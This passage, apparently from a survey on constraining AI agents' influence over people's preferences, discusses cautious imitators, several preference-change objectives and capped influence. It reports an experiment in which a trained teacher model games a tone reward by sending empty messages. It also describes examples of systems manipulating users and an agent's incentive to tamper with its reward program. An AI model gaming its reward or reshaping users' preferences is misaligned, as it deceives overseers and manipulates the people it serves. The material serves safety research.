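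They also trained a language model to play a teacher whose reward was the positive tone of a simulated student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a divergence budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student replied with empty messages. With a budget of 10, this happened less consistently. A separate model judged the original teacher to be better in 89 per cent of comparisons at a budget of 20 and 85 per cent at a budget of 10. The results come from only three trained teachers for each budget, after the researchers excluded one that had learned little. They support the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple behavior that is unlikely under the base model, but they do not test the whole theorem.

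Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with a probability equal to the remainder. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people themselves. This resembles the cautious rule for effects that the data can only bound. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such an imitator, and even a perfect one would permit influence that the trusted people sometimes exert.

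### Constraining how preferences change

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose actions can change what a person wants. One of them judges outcomes by the preferences the person would have had if the agent had done nothing. They consider this objective implicitly similar to the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues, and they show that it can still lead to influence, using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does not pursue it on his own. If an assistant motivated him to become one, he would come to hate the life and want to leave it. An assistant following this objective would motivate him anyway, because the preferences he would have had without its influence favor becoming a poet.

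Another objective maximizes the person's satisfaction at each moment, but rules out influence by requiring that their preferences develop exactly as they would have without the agent. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing. The requirement would also prevent a tutor from giving a student a love of mathematics.

A third objective permits influence if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This protects Bob, who hates conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if the system turned him into a believer. The system must not show him such material, because that would be worse than doing nothing by his current preferences. But when a person's possible sets of preferences conflict seriously, inaction can again be the only option left. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers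 have to choose between excessive caution and difficult judgments about which influence is legitimate.

Kanwal and Tran allow some change in preferences but limit its size and speed. Let θ_t be a person's preferences at time t, π the agent's policy and π₀ the reference policy. They define the influence at time t as

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]),

where d measures distance. No single Δ(t) may exceed a fixed limit, and their sum over time may not exceed a budget. A lasting change counts again at every step, so it uses more of the budget than a temporary one. Like a cap on the change in a belief, this restricts influence on the person whether or not it pays.

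This limit compares expected preferences, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If an operator applied it to the average across a news app's readers, the app could push half of them politically left and half right without changing that average. The stricter rule of Carroll and colleagues would detect this, because it compares the whole distribution of preferences over time. Kanwal and Tran have not tested their proposal, and they leave open how to represent preferences, which reference to use and how large the limits should be.

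### Where the constrained model fits

A capped effect fits best when an operator chooses from a short, fixed list of actions and can measure the influence that matters. For example, the coaching company could write 12 reminders, assign them at random, ask users a month later whether they feel able to exercise without the app, and cap the rise in dependence separately for each group it is worried about. If all 12 reminders had a true effect of 2, there would be a 24 per cent chance that at least one would pass, given the earlier cap and estimation errors. Retesting the selected reminder would reduce the chance of accepting a harmful one to below 1 per cent. The company would still need an acceptable reference message, and a month might be too short to detect slow changes.

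A path-specific objective is suitable when side effects are unlikely. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable for parts of a system that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes an agent's reward. Ordinary work would rarely alter that program by accident, so removing the incentive to tamper with it could be enough.

A chatbot that writes its own replies over months of conversation fits neither description. It has no fixed list of actions to test, it can learn which users are susceptible to influence, and almost everything useful it does changes what users believe.
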